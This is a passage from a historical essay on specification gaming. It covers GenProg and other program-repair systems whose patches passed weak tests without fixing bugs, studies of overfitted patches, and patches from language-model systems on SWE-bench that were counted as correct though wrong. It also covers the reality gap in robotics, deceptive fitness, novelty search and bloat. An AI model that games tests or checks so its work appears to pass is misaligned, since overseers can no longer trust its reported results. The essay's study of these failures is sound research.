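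Such accidents were only one source of the field. In 1996, before Feldt's simulator went wrong, Jones and two colleagues had published a method for generating test data with a genetic algorithm. Feldt also describes work by Nigel Tracey and colleagues that searched for inputs on which a program breaks its formal specification. Each input is scored by how close it comes to causing a violation. For example, if a program's output must never exceed 100, an input that produces 97 gets a better score than one that produces 60, and the search continues from the better input. Tracey's group used a related method on a real safety-critical system and found inputs that triggered errors.

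Feldt had generalised from his own case. He stated that evolutionary algorithms exploit weaknesses in the software around them, cited another researcher's experience and designed a tool that depended on this being true. The 1999 title generalises similarly about fitness functions. Both go further than Sims's remark because they treat the exploit as useful information about a fault that someone should find, whether in the specification or the code.

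Feldt, however, was studying how to find faults in software that people write, not how to get a search to do what its designer intends. In his workbench, an exploit is the desired result. A search can still score well without doing what was intended, because a test may be new without being useful. Feldt left the programmer to judge which tests were useful, and warned that a large number of automatically generated tests could create a false sense of security.

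An exploit also helps to find a fault only if someone recognises it. The NaN brakes were suspiciously good, the piles of rock looked absurd to an expert, and a 20-metre lens was plainly impractical. A smaller fault might have gone unnoticed. If Feldt's simulator had understated every force by a tenth, it would have approved programs that put 400 kilonewtons on a cable with a limit of 360. Their scores would have looked like those of ordinary good brakes.

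## Program repair by genetic programming, and patches that only pass the tests

Feldt's workbench evolved tests that exposed faults in programs. In 2009, four researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico used genetic programming to correct such faults. Their system, GenProg, took a buggy program and a set of tests, and evolved changes to the program until one version passed every test. Many of the versions it accepted were still broken, or broken in a new way. Other software engineers later measured how often this happened, and the problem became a research topic known as overfitting.

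### How GenProg repairs a program

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues presented the method in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. It works on existing C programs and uses tests instead of a formal description of what the programs should do. In a companion paper, *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues divide the tests into negative tests, which trigger the bug, and positive tests, which cover behaviour the program has to keep.

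GenProg first runs the tests and records which statements each one executes, since the bug probably lies in code that the failing tests reach. It then randomly edits that code. An edit can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with another. GenProg never writes new code, because its designers assumed that a programmer who got something wrong in one place had probably got it right in another.

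GenProg scores a patch by applying it, running the tests and adding up the ones that pass, with some tests counting for more than others. Patches with high scores are more likely to survive, and crossover and mutation turn them into new patches. The search ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out. If a patch succeeds, GenProg then removes any edits it doesn't need.

*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out that GenProg treats a patch that passes all the tests as correct. GenProg also stops at the first such patch, so a single bad patch that passes can ruin a run, whereas a falling tower in one of Sims's runs had to outbreed its rivals first.

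### Tests that a broken program can pass

Most of the stories about GenProg come from a conference keynote by Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One of the first programs his team tried to repair was nullhttpd, a small web server. Attackers could remotely exploit a bug in how it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The team supplied five tests, such as fetching the index page, and GenProg repaired the bug by removing the POST feature.

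Suppose five ordinary tests are worth one point each and a test that simulates the attack is worth ten. None of the ordinary tests uses POST.

| Version of the server | Ordinary tests passed | Attack blocked? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | No | 5 |
| POST removed | 5 | Yes | 15 |
| Bug properly fixed | 5 | Yes | 15 |

The last two versions get the same score, and removing a feature usually takes fewer edits than fixing it. If a sixth ordinary test sends a legitimate POST request, the proper fix scores 16 and the server without POST support stays at 15. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test did produce a high-quality repair.

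The best-known story concerns a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on it, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. A test of this kind takes only a few lines of Python:

```
def passes(output):
    for i in range(len(output) - 1):
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

The function compares each item with the next and rejects the output if any pair is in the wrong order. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the function gives the following results for some possible outputs.

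| Output | Pairs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 and 1 | Fail |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | Pass |
| 5 | None | Pass |
| Empty list | None | Pass |

An empty list has no pairs, so nothing in it can be out of order. GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list.

Running the same check on more inputs would not have helped, because the empty list passes every time. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would exclude the empty list but still allow 0, 0, 0. A complete test also has to confirm that each item occurs as often in the output as in the input. Feldt's small specification for finding the largest item in a list had similarly required the result to come from the list.

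### Deleted answers and sleeping programs

In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. According to Weimer, one candidate deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, add that the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. They say the researchers saw the scores jump, then inspected the programs and found them still broken.

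The sorting program passed a test that was too weak. Here a candidate damaged the test itself by deleting the file of answers, which it could reach because it ran on the same disk. If the whole population then got perfect scores, the candidate gained no advantage over its siblings, so selection can't have favoured it for the deletion, which needed only one chance edit.

The sleeping programs are weaker evidence of specification gaming. Random edits often create infinite loops, so the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. A sleeping program uses almost none, so some candidates slept forever without reaching the limit. Lehman and colleagues write that GenProg produced them in response to the limit, which suggests that selection favoured them. Weimer's slides list them among several problems with containing the candidates. Other programs killed the command shell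 that had launched them, used so much memory that Linux shut down GenProg, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam. A program could do any of these things without scoring well, and one that sleeps forever never prints a right answer.

GenProg also accepted versions of PHP, a programming language, that crashed. When a program ends, Unix reports a status number. Its upper eight bits hold the exit code, which is 0 for success, and its lower bits identify the signal that killed the program, if there was one. GenProg's test code checked only the upper bits, which are 0 when a signal kills the program, so it counted these crashes as successes.

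| What happened | Number reported | Upper bits | GenProg's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests passed (exit code 0) | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| A test failed (exit code 1) | 256 | 1 | Reject |
| The program crashed (signal 11) | 11 | 0 | Accept |

The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. A patch that made PHP crash could therefore crash the test script too and be counted as passing.

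Weimer concluded from all this that a repair can be no better than the repair technique or the test suite, whichever is worse. He compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bath as told and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. He asked his colleagues to check whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass their tests, and he made test quality the first of three challenges for the field. In 2010, Fast, Le Goues and colleagues on the GenProg team had already called their own test-based fitness function "likely too simplistic for larger programs and more complex bugs" in *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*.

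### Plausible patches and correct patches

In GenProg's most famous result, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. The team published its patches and test code, which allowed Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) to check them in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They also examined two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving patches, and AE, which tries possible patches in a fixed order.

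They called a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Each of the three systems was supposed to accept only plausible patches, but 304 of GenProg's 414 patches gave a wrong output for at least one input in the suite used to validate them.

All 304 patches were for two programs. PHP had 167, because of the faulty test code. The other 137 were for libtiff, an image-handling library, where 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, not the image. The libtiff developers had apparently written those scripts themselves.

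Weimer had told his audience about the crashing PHP two years before anyone published a recount, and it had circulated since then as an amusing story about an exploit. In his slides, he presented it as a lesson about connecting GenProg to other people's tests. He may have realised that the published total might include such patches, but nothing in the slides indicates this.

Qi and colleagues compared each remaining patch with the developers' fix. Whenever they judged a plausible patch to be wrong, they produced a test that it failed, so readers didn't have to trust their judgement.

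| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

The last column counts patches that have the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or making a function stop early, though some looked more complicated. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature, as GenProg had removed the web server's support for POST requests. One patch removed a faulty security check from libtiff and reopened a vulnerability that let remote attackers run code. Others left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing non-empty files.

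Qi and colleagues explain why nobody had needed stronger tests before. Human developers understand the program and want to fix it, so a few tests are enough to catch their mistakes, but an automatic system has only the tests to guide it. The geological criterion in Schoenauer's experiment had failed for a similar reason.

### A repair system that can only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only removes functionality, to see how much the three systems' more elaborate searches had achieved. Kali can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. In the results they report, it never considered more than 1,700 patches for any defect, and it usually found a plausible one within tens of minutes.

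Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, so it did at least as well as each of the other systems. Its 3 correct patches were for bugs where the right fix was to delete or skip code. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for repairing software, but they thought its patches could help a programmer find the faulty code. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), a study of Java programs, describes Kali's main purpose as identifying weak test suites. If a program still passes its tests after Kali removes a feature, the tests don't cover that feature, so Kali automates a version of Weimer's question about the empty program.

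Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They fixed the test code, added a test to expose each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none.

They offer two explanations. GenProg can only rearrange code that the program already contains, and very few of these bugs have a correct fix of that kind. A newer system with a larger range of edits could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. The score also does little to guide the search. Most of the defects had a single negative test, so the unpatched program already passed every test except one, and no score was possible between that and passing them all. Taylor and Massey's coasting swimmers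 got stuck in a similar way.

Lehman described patching fitness functions as normal, but the result here was odd because once the patching had closed the loopholes, the search found no real repairs.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, then examined the patches available to two newer systems. Each defect typically had at most one correct patch, while incorrect patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If a defect has one correct patch and 100 incorrect ones that pass, a system that tries them in random order and stops at the first success has a 1 in 101 chance of returning the correct one. To do better, it needs information besides the tests. Qi and colleagues had suggested several sources, including the characteristics of human-written patches.

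Their counts have limits. The GenProg team chose the 105 defects, and 36 of them turned out to be deliberate feature changes, not bugs. Deletion would also work less well in programs with more thorough tests.

### Keeping some of the tests back

Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's four creators, wrote the other major study of 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used the standard machine learning method of training a system on one set of data and evaluating it on another. They gave the repair system one set of tests and kept back a second set to evaluate its patches. A patch overfits if it passes the first set but fails some of the second.

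This requires two good sets of tests for every program, which real software rarely has. The researchers therefore used homework from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis. Students had written six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, and their submissions included 998 different buggy versions. The instructor wrote one set of tests based on the assignment. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other set, which covered every branch of a model solution.

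In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to try to repair 778 buggy programs. Each system made 20 attempts per program with each of four portions of the tests (a quarter, half, three-quarters and all), for a total of 62,240 attempts per system.

| | GenProg | RSRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one patch that passed the supplied tests | 59.9% | 57.1% |
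| Held-out tests passed by the median patch | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Held-out tests passed on average | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Patches overfitted less when the repair system had more tests. Programs that already passed most of their tests gained little, and the systems were at least as likely to break something in them as to fix it. Patches built from KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built from the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the model solution.

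One of these patches shows how overfitting happens. A student's program for finding the median failed when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. It passed five of KLEE's six tests and six of the instructor's seven. Using KLEE's tests, GenProg removed one of the program's conditions and added a rule that effectively returned the third number if the second was smaller than the first.

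| Numbers | Median | Patched program returns | Set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | KLEE's |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 | Instructor's |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 | Instructor's |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 | Instructor's |

Only one of KLEE's tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. When the second of three different numbers is smaller than the first, the third can be the lowest, the middle or the highest, and the rule is right only when it is the middle. The patched program passed all six of KLEE's tests, up from five, but only five of the instructor's seven, down from six.

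Smith and colleagues also tried two possible remedies. The first, removing unnecessary edits from patches, made no difference. The second was to collect several patches for the same bug and choose the output by vote, as Feldt had originally planned for his aircraft brakes. With good tests, the patches were too similar for voting to help, and with poor tests it helped very little.

The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked but learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, and their final programs often failed tests from the other set. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' patches and the automatic ones. The students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the results may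 not carry over to large programs.

### Overfitting as a research problem

By the end of 2015, software engineers had definitions of plausible, correct and overfitted patches, public collections of bugs for measuring them, and several proposed remedies. This work meets the standard for posing a research problem more fully than any of the earlier cases. Thompson studied the robustness of evolved circuits for years, but mostly within one laboratory and for one kind of device. Research on overfitted patches spread to other groups, who tested one another's explanations.

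*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried generating extra tests automatically for 224 bugs in Java programs. It found that the extra tests could change the resulting patch but were not effective at turning an incorrect patch into a correct one. In 2018, Le, Thung, Le Goues and colleagues found that patches also overfitted when systems derived them by logical reasoning about the program instead of by trial and error. The overfitting therefore came from using a limited set of tests to define success, not from evolution or random search.

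GenProg's creators took part in this work and did not play down the problem. Weimer commented on a draft of the paper by Qi and colleagues, who thanked him for "very useful and enlightening feedback". Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Automated Program Repair*, listed patch quality among the field's main technical challenges. When GenProg's four creators received a prize for the influence of their 2009 paper, they called their talk *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (2019), a title that could serve as a short definition of specification gaming. In June 2025 Qi and colleagues gave a similar prize talk about their critique.

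None of this work seems to have come from AI safety. Neither of the 2015 studies discusses the field, and both appeared before Amodei and colleagues made "reward hacking" a common term in 2016. Both studies use concepts from software testing, and Smith and colleagues took the word "overfitting" from machine learning, where it was already standard. The repair researchers reached a similar problem because they wanted patches that programmers could use.

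Calling the problem overfitting also limited what they studied. An overfitted program does well on the tests used to produce it and worse on others, so researchers can detect it with held-out tests. This works for the median program and the web server. It would not have caught the sorting program if the held-out tests had also checked only the order of the output. A candidate that deletes the answer files could delete the held-out answers too, and a version of PHP that crashes its own test script would crash it on any test. Qi and colleagues found the PHP fault but treated it as an error in the test code, to be corrected before the main analysis.

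Their recommendations are also limited to program repair. They advise designers to check a program's actual output, search a richer set of patches and use information beyond the tests. They don't ask, and didn't need to ask, whether a robot's reward or a geologist's criterion would fail in the same way. They also don't consider a system that does more damage as its search improves, and in their field a stronger search was part of the solution.

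### Patches written by language models

Language models have since replaced evolution in much of this work, and a patch still usually counts as a fix if it passes the tests. In 2025 You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu checked patches from three systems based on language models in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* SWE-bench is a collection of real problems reported to open-source projects, and they used a subset that people had screened for quality.

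The benchmark did not run all of a project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' full suite. The researchers then generated new tests to compare each plausible patch with the developers' own, and 29.6% of the plausible patches behaved differently. Two good fixes can treat an unusual input differently, but on inspection 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong. Together, these weaknesses had raised the systems' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

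That is a much smaller error than in GenProg's results, where only 2 of the 18 defects with a plausible patch had a correct one. The bugs and tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a language model is given a description of the problem and has been trained on a great deal of human code, and Qi and colleagues had argued in 2015 that repair systems needed this kind of information. It makes a plausible patch much more likely to be correct, though the correct patches still can't be identified from the tests alone.

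## How far evolutionary researchers generalised from the failures

The researchers who studied overfitted patches were mostly software engineers. Researchers in evolutionary computation had meanwhile formed general ideas about how selection goes wrong, and four of these have a substantial literature: robots evolved in simulation tend to fail in the physical world, good fitness functions are hard to write, following a score can lead a search away from the highest-scoring solution, and evolved programs tend to accumulate useless code. All four ideas grew out of failures like those that Sims and Layzell encountered, but not all of them are about specification gaming.

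### Robots that worked only in simulation

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks warned early about the reality gap in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He wrote that a real sensor gives at best a fuzzy reading of what it is supposed to measure, and often returns something completely different.

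Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, three of Thompson's colleagues at Sussex, then tested how much the noise in a simulation matters. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), they built a simulation of the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, from measurements of a real one. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had no random noise, as much as the real robot, or twice as much, and they did five runs for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the evolved networks into the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

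| Noise in the simulation | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective and there were few runs, so the averages are weak evidence. The individual failures are more informative. In the simulation without noise, one controller always turned exactly ninety degrees, which took the robot around the room in a repeated circuit and earned a good score. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it strayed from the circuit, and it hit things because its network was blind on one side.

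Another controller came to depend on the doubled noise. It steered towards the lamp with two sensors, but when it faced the lamp squarely, both were lit too weakly to register. In simulation, noise occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot drove forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and made very little progress. Husbands and Harvey had earlier suggested that extra noise might help by blurring a simulator's faults, but here the controller evolved to exploit the noise itself. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that too much or too little noise makes available "whole different classes of behaviours" that score well in simulation and are bound to fail outside it.

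### Making a simulator's errors useless

Two years later Jakobi gave up on accuracy. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulation has to be right only about the things a controller relies on. He divided the contents of a simulator into a "base set" and "implementation aspects". The base set consists of real interactions that are sufficient for the task, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Implementation aspects are the filler a programmer has to invent so that the simulated world is complete. His method has three steps:

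1. Choose a base set and model it, however roughly.
2. Vary all the filler at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can score reliably by using it.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

The variation has to come between trials. Noise that is present in every trial is a dependable feature of the simulated world, as the light-seeking robot had shown. Suppose a controller's trick works for only one of the four values that some piece of filler can take. If the filler is fixed at that value, the trick succeeds in every trial. If the value changes at random between trials, the controller succeeds 25% of the time on average and loses to one that does the job properly 80% of the time. (Jakobi's controllers had to keep passing, unlike Ofria's organisms.)

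In Jakobi's first experiment, a Khepera robot went down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of simulating the junction, he had the program move the robot partway through each trial from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so he made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

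The simulation needed about 300 lines of code, and four hours of computing replaced more than 17 months of continuous trials on a real robot. The real Khepera then turned the correct way in all 60 trials, 20 of them in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation. In the other experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a triangle rather than a square under disco lighting. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials, and one of the failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the lights.

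The method introduces so much variation that a task becomes harder to learn. For the triangle experiment, Jakobi had to abandon the kind of network that earlier researchers had used because no network of that kind became reliable. The method also prevents evolution from using anything the programmer has not thought of. Jakobi acknowledged this and called Thompson's circuit a "beautiful example" of what a minimal simulation rules out.

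Sims and Cheney repaired one fault at a time, whereas Jakobi's method is meant to work for faults that nobody has found. He also looked beyond evolved robots, citing the story, which may be a legend, of a military neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell morning photographs from afternoon ones. He said that no such network could evolve in a minimal simulation, and he saw no reason why conventional engineers couldn't adapt the technique.

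Jakobi's method works only if the fitness criterion is "set up correctly", a condition he states in passing. The controllers that score reliably have to be the ones that do the task. The method would not have prevented Sims's falling towers, because a tall body would still fall over and cover the distance however much the simulator varied friction or gravity.

### Fish that would not school

The hard part of evolving a more complicated behaviour was setting up the criterion correctly. In 1996 Zaera, Cliff and Bruten reported in *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviours in Synthetic Fish* that they had evolved simulated fish that gathered together and fish that spread out, but not fish that swam in schools.

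Schools of fish are easy to program by hand. In Craig Reynolds's program Boids, each simulated bird avoids hitting its neighbours, matches their velocity and stays near them, which produces a convincing flock. Ward, Gobet and Kendall, in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* (2001), report that Zaera's group applied these rules to their fish, but that the rules were insufficient as a fitness function.

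Rules that make fish school are not necessarily a good test of whether they are schooling. If a score rewards fish for staying close together, a motionless huddle does very well. If the score also rewards facing the same way, the fish can huddle in parallel. If it rewards speed as well, and the fish start side by side, they can all swim straight ahead while ignoring one another.

Zaera and colleagues looked for a better measure, but to their knowledge nobody studying collective behaviour in real or artificial animals had ever measured schooling with a single number. They concluded that writing an effective fitness function can be at least as difficult as designing the controller by hand, and they expected the same difficulty to arise in many other domains.

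Jakobi and colleagues had met a smaller version of the problem. They wanted robots that could turn both left and right, so they adapted another group's score for obstacle avoidance. In the new formula, left and right turns cancelled each other out, while repeated turns in one direction lowered the score. Only 2 of the 15 controllers they evolved made the robot turn both ways. The others made it follow walls, or turn or loop in one direction.

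One response was to get rid of the fitness function. Channon argued for this in a master's thesis supervised by Harvey, *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (1996), on the grounds that nobody can specify what intelligence is. Ward and colleagues tried something similar with simulated fish, both predators and prey, which gained and lost energy over their lifetimes. None of the rules referred to schooling.

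But the program selected animals to reproduce based on their energy, so the energy values were a specification too. In a typical simulation, a prey fish gained 20 units from a meal and lost 5 when a predator bit it, so a fish bitten three times per meal would still gain energy. Anyone who expected danger to drive the fish into schools would have needed to set such values correctly.

### A survey of fitness functions

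In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) reviewed the work that had used real robots. They thought researchers had dealt with many of the early concerns about transfer from simulation to real robots, but that concerns about fitness evaluation "remain largely unresolved".

They sorted fitness functions by how much the designer had to know about the solution in advance. The obstacle-avoidance score from Sussex rewards fast wheels and balanced turns, so it largely describes how a good robot moves. A designer could instead give one point for reaching the far side of the room and leave the method open. But at first hardly any robot would score, so selection would have almost no differences in score to act on, as Layzell found when he rewarded only oscillation.

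Most researchers had chosen detailed fitness functions. Nelson and colleagues found that much of the work on simple tasks used complex functions that pushed robots towards a solution the designers already knew. This undermined the field's purpose, which was to produce controllers that people could not design themselves. The most complex behaviours anyone had evolved combined three or four basic ones.

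In work on complex tasks, according to the survey, the fitness function often limits how good a controller can become. The usual sign is a plateau late in the run, when better controllers no longer score higher than worse ones. This differs from specification gaming, where an exploit usually makes the score rise sharply, as Feldt and Krčah both saw. The survey's introduction discusses the labour of writing fitness functions and the lack of originality in the results, but it does not mention robots that score well without doing the task.

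### Scores that lead the wrong way

Researchers call a problem deceptive when rising scores lead a search away from the best answer. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, compare a population to hikers who are looking for the highest mountain in a country but can see only the ground around them. In a deceptive problem, most slopes lead up the wrong mountain.

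In a toy example with four-bit strings, 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus the number of 1s in it, so 0000 scores 3, 0001 scores 2 and 0111 scores 0. For any string with one or two 1s, the only one-bit change that raises the score is turning a 1 into a 0. A population will therefore usually end up at 0000, which differs from the best string in every bit.

In this example, the designer would be satisfied with the highest-scoring string if the search could find it. In specification gaming, the search finds a high-scoring candidate that the designer does not want. Sims's towers were a case of gaming, since a taller tower always scored higher. Taylor and Massey's coasting swimmers were closer to deception, because a creature that kept swimming would have outscored them. The two problems need different remedies, because a more powerful search would get past the coasting swimmers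 but would produce taller towers in Sims's case.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dealt with deception by ignoring the objective. They introduced their method, novelty search, in 2008 and gave a full account of it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the others. The program records some feature of each candidate's behaviour, such as where a robot ends up, and compares it with the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. If *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances from a candidate's behaviour to its *k* nearest neighbours, then

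novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*.

A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero. One that reaches an unexplored corner scores well, but its descendants lose that advantage once the corner fills up, so the population has to keep moving.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes. In the harder maze, some dead ends come close to the goal, and the correct route at first leads away from it. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, one rewarded novel finishing points, and one chose parents at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze, and a run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

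| Selection method | Successes, medium maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting near the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze it worked, but took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search.

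When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the hard maze's outer wall, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the ordinary score. A robot that got outside could keep ending up in new places just by going further away. This satisfied the novelty measure without helping to solve the maze, which looks a lot like specification gaming.

Novelty search also needs a good measure, because someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count and write the test for success. It may also find simulator bugs sooner than an ordinary search would. Stanley had helped to create NERO, a video game in which players train simulated robots. Lehman and colleagues recount that during its development, a bug in the game engine let the robots evolve a wiggle that took them up vertical walls. In a maze with the same bug, novelty search would reward a wall-climbing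 robot for finishing in places that no other robot had reached.

### Programs that grow without improving

Bloat is the tendency of programs in genetic programming to keep getting longer without scoring better. Much of the extra code does nothing, like a branch that never runs or one that adds zero.

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Crossover usually does harm if it happens to replace code that was doing something. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this as a formula. Let *c* be the chance that a program undergoes crossover, *h* the chance that a change to working code is harmful, *w* the amount of working code and *n* the program's total length. The share of its offspring that escape damage is then

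1 − *c* × *h* × (*w*/*n*).

If *c* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, a program with 20 working instructions and no padding has 28% of its offspring escape damage. Adding 180 useless instructions raises that to about 93%. The two versions do exactly the same thing, so if programs produce offspring in proportion to their scores, the padded one has more than three times as many undamaged offspring. The slower Avida organisms that won at high mutation rates had a similar advantage.

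In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli offered another explanation. They evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail of food, with and without selection for fitness, and found that selection made the programs grow. They argued that once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new versions of programs it already has, and most of the possible versions are long. For example, the expression *x* can be written in 2 ways with one added zero (*x* + 0 and 0 + *x*), 6 ways with two and 20 ways with three. They expected the same growth wherever a search uses a fixed score and lets candidates vary in length.

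Bloat shows that selection favours anything that helps a lineage persist, including code that adds nothing to the score. It is not specification gaming in the ordinary sense, because a bloated program may do its job perfectly well. Researchers responded by limiting the size of programs or penalising length, but a length penalty can itself lead to specification gaming by favouring short programs that do the task badly. If a program can earn up to 10 points but loses 0.2 for each instruction, a perfect program with 40 instructions scores 2, while a single instruction that earns 3 points scores 2.8.

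### Kuhn, Merton and what counts as a discovery

In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued, in *Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery*, that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that something is there and what it is, and that different people can do these years apart. His main example was oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide, and the next year he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had recognised a distinct gas that makes up part of the atmosphere, but he thought it contained a "principle of acidity", an idea later chemists abandoned. Kuhn concluded that oxygen has no exact discovery date or single discoverer.

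Sims attributed the twitching swimmers to bugs in simulated physics, and Zaera's group attributed their failure to the difficulty of writing fitness functions. In Kuhn's terms, they had recognised that something was there. Unlike Priestley, who described oxygen in terms of the nonexistent phlogiston, they described what they found correctly, but more narrowly than the later concept of specification gaming does.

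On the three steps that this history distinguishes, the field's four ideas got to different points.

| Idea | How researchers could measure the failure | How far they took it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality gap | Load the controller into a real robot | A research problem |
| Difficulty of writing fitness functions | No general method | A generalisation; some study of how to design them |
| Deception | Count the runs that reach the goal | A research problem |
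| Bloat | Count the instructions | A research problem |

Evolutionary researchers turned the reality gap, deception and bloat from recurring nuisances into research problems, with definitions, experiments and competing remedies. They did less to develop the idea closest to specification gaming, probably because the other failures can be measured without settling what the designer really wanted. To measure how often a score gets gamed, a researcher needs some other way to tell whether a candidate did what was intended. If that were easy to compute, it would have been the fitness function. Zaera and colleagues, for example, had no numerical measure of schooling, so they could neither select for it nor measure how far their fish fell short.

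The sociologist Robert Merton's work on multiple discovery helps in judging how much significance to give these scattered remarks. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that scientists normally make the same discovery several times independently, once the necessary knowledge is available. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest more. If he was right, it is unsurprising that Sims, Feldt, Ofria and others all saw evolution exploit their mistakes, since anyone who ran a strong search against a score that was easy to compute was likely to see it.

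However, there were fewer independent discoveries than papers. Thompson, Layzell, Jakobi, Husbands, Harvey and Channon all worked at Sussex, and Taylor and Massey were rebuilding Sims's system from his papers. Feldt in Gothenburg and Ofria in the United States are more likely to have made their discoveries independently.

Merton also warned against finding a modern idea in every older remark that resembles it. He liked to quote the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that everything of importance "has been said before by somebody who did not discover it". Merton's test was whether the earlier writer had drawn the consequences. Taylor and Massey concluded that patching a score in ever more detail would defeat the purpose of automatic design, and Zaera and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about evolved controllers in general. In Merton's terms both were anticipations, because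 they had the general point and some of its implications. Sims's warning about physics is further from the modern idea, because it did not cover scores.

### Routine engineering or a divided problem

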